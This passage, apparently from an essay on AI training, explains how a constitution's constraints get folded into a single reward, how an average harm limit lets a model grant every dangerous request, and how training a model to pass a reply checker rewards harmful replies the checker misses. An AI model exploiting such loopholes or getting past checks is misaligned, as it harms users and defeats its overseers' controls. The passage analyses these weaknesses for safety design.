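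A constitution is separate from the task only until training begins. Suppose a developer trains one model to score a reply's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, then rewards the language model with the first score minus λ times the second. The developer can test or replace either scoring model separately, but the language model learns only from the combined score. A very helpful, slightly harmful reply can receive the same reward as a harmless, moderately helpful one, so the reward alone does not indicate that the first reply violated a constraint.

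The developer could instead adjust λ during training to keep the average harm below a limit. This is separation in optimisation. Because the limit applies to an average, harmless replies can offset harmful ones, just as the courier's days in the town centre offset extra risk at the fence. If one request in a hundred asks for something dangerous, and the limit allows harm in 1 per cent of replies, a model that grants every dangerous request and answers all the others harmlessly stays within the limit. A separate limit for each type of request would be closer to a constraint, but the developer would have to list the types.

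A third option is to have another program check each reply and block those that break a rule. This is separation in execution, and it works even if training has left the model willing to write a harmful reply. It has the same weakness as Barrington's vetoer. If developers also train the model to get its replies past the checker, they reward it for harmful replies that the checker misses.

A constraint can be written separately from the task reward and still be trained through a single scalar. If the model can always obey the constraint, this may lead to the same behaviour as a filter would. It does so when the penalty is large enough, the harm score is accurate and training finds an optimal policy. When these conditions aren't met, people can still use the written rule to recognise a violation, even one that the reward favoured, and to correct the scores or the penalty, but only if someone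 compares the model's conduct with the rule.
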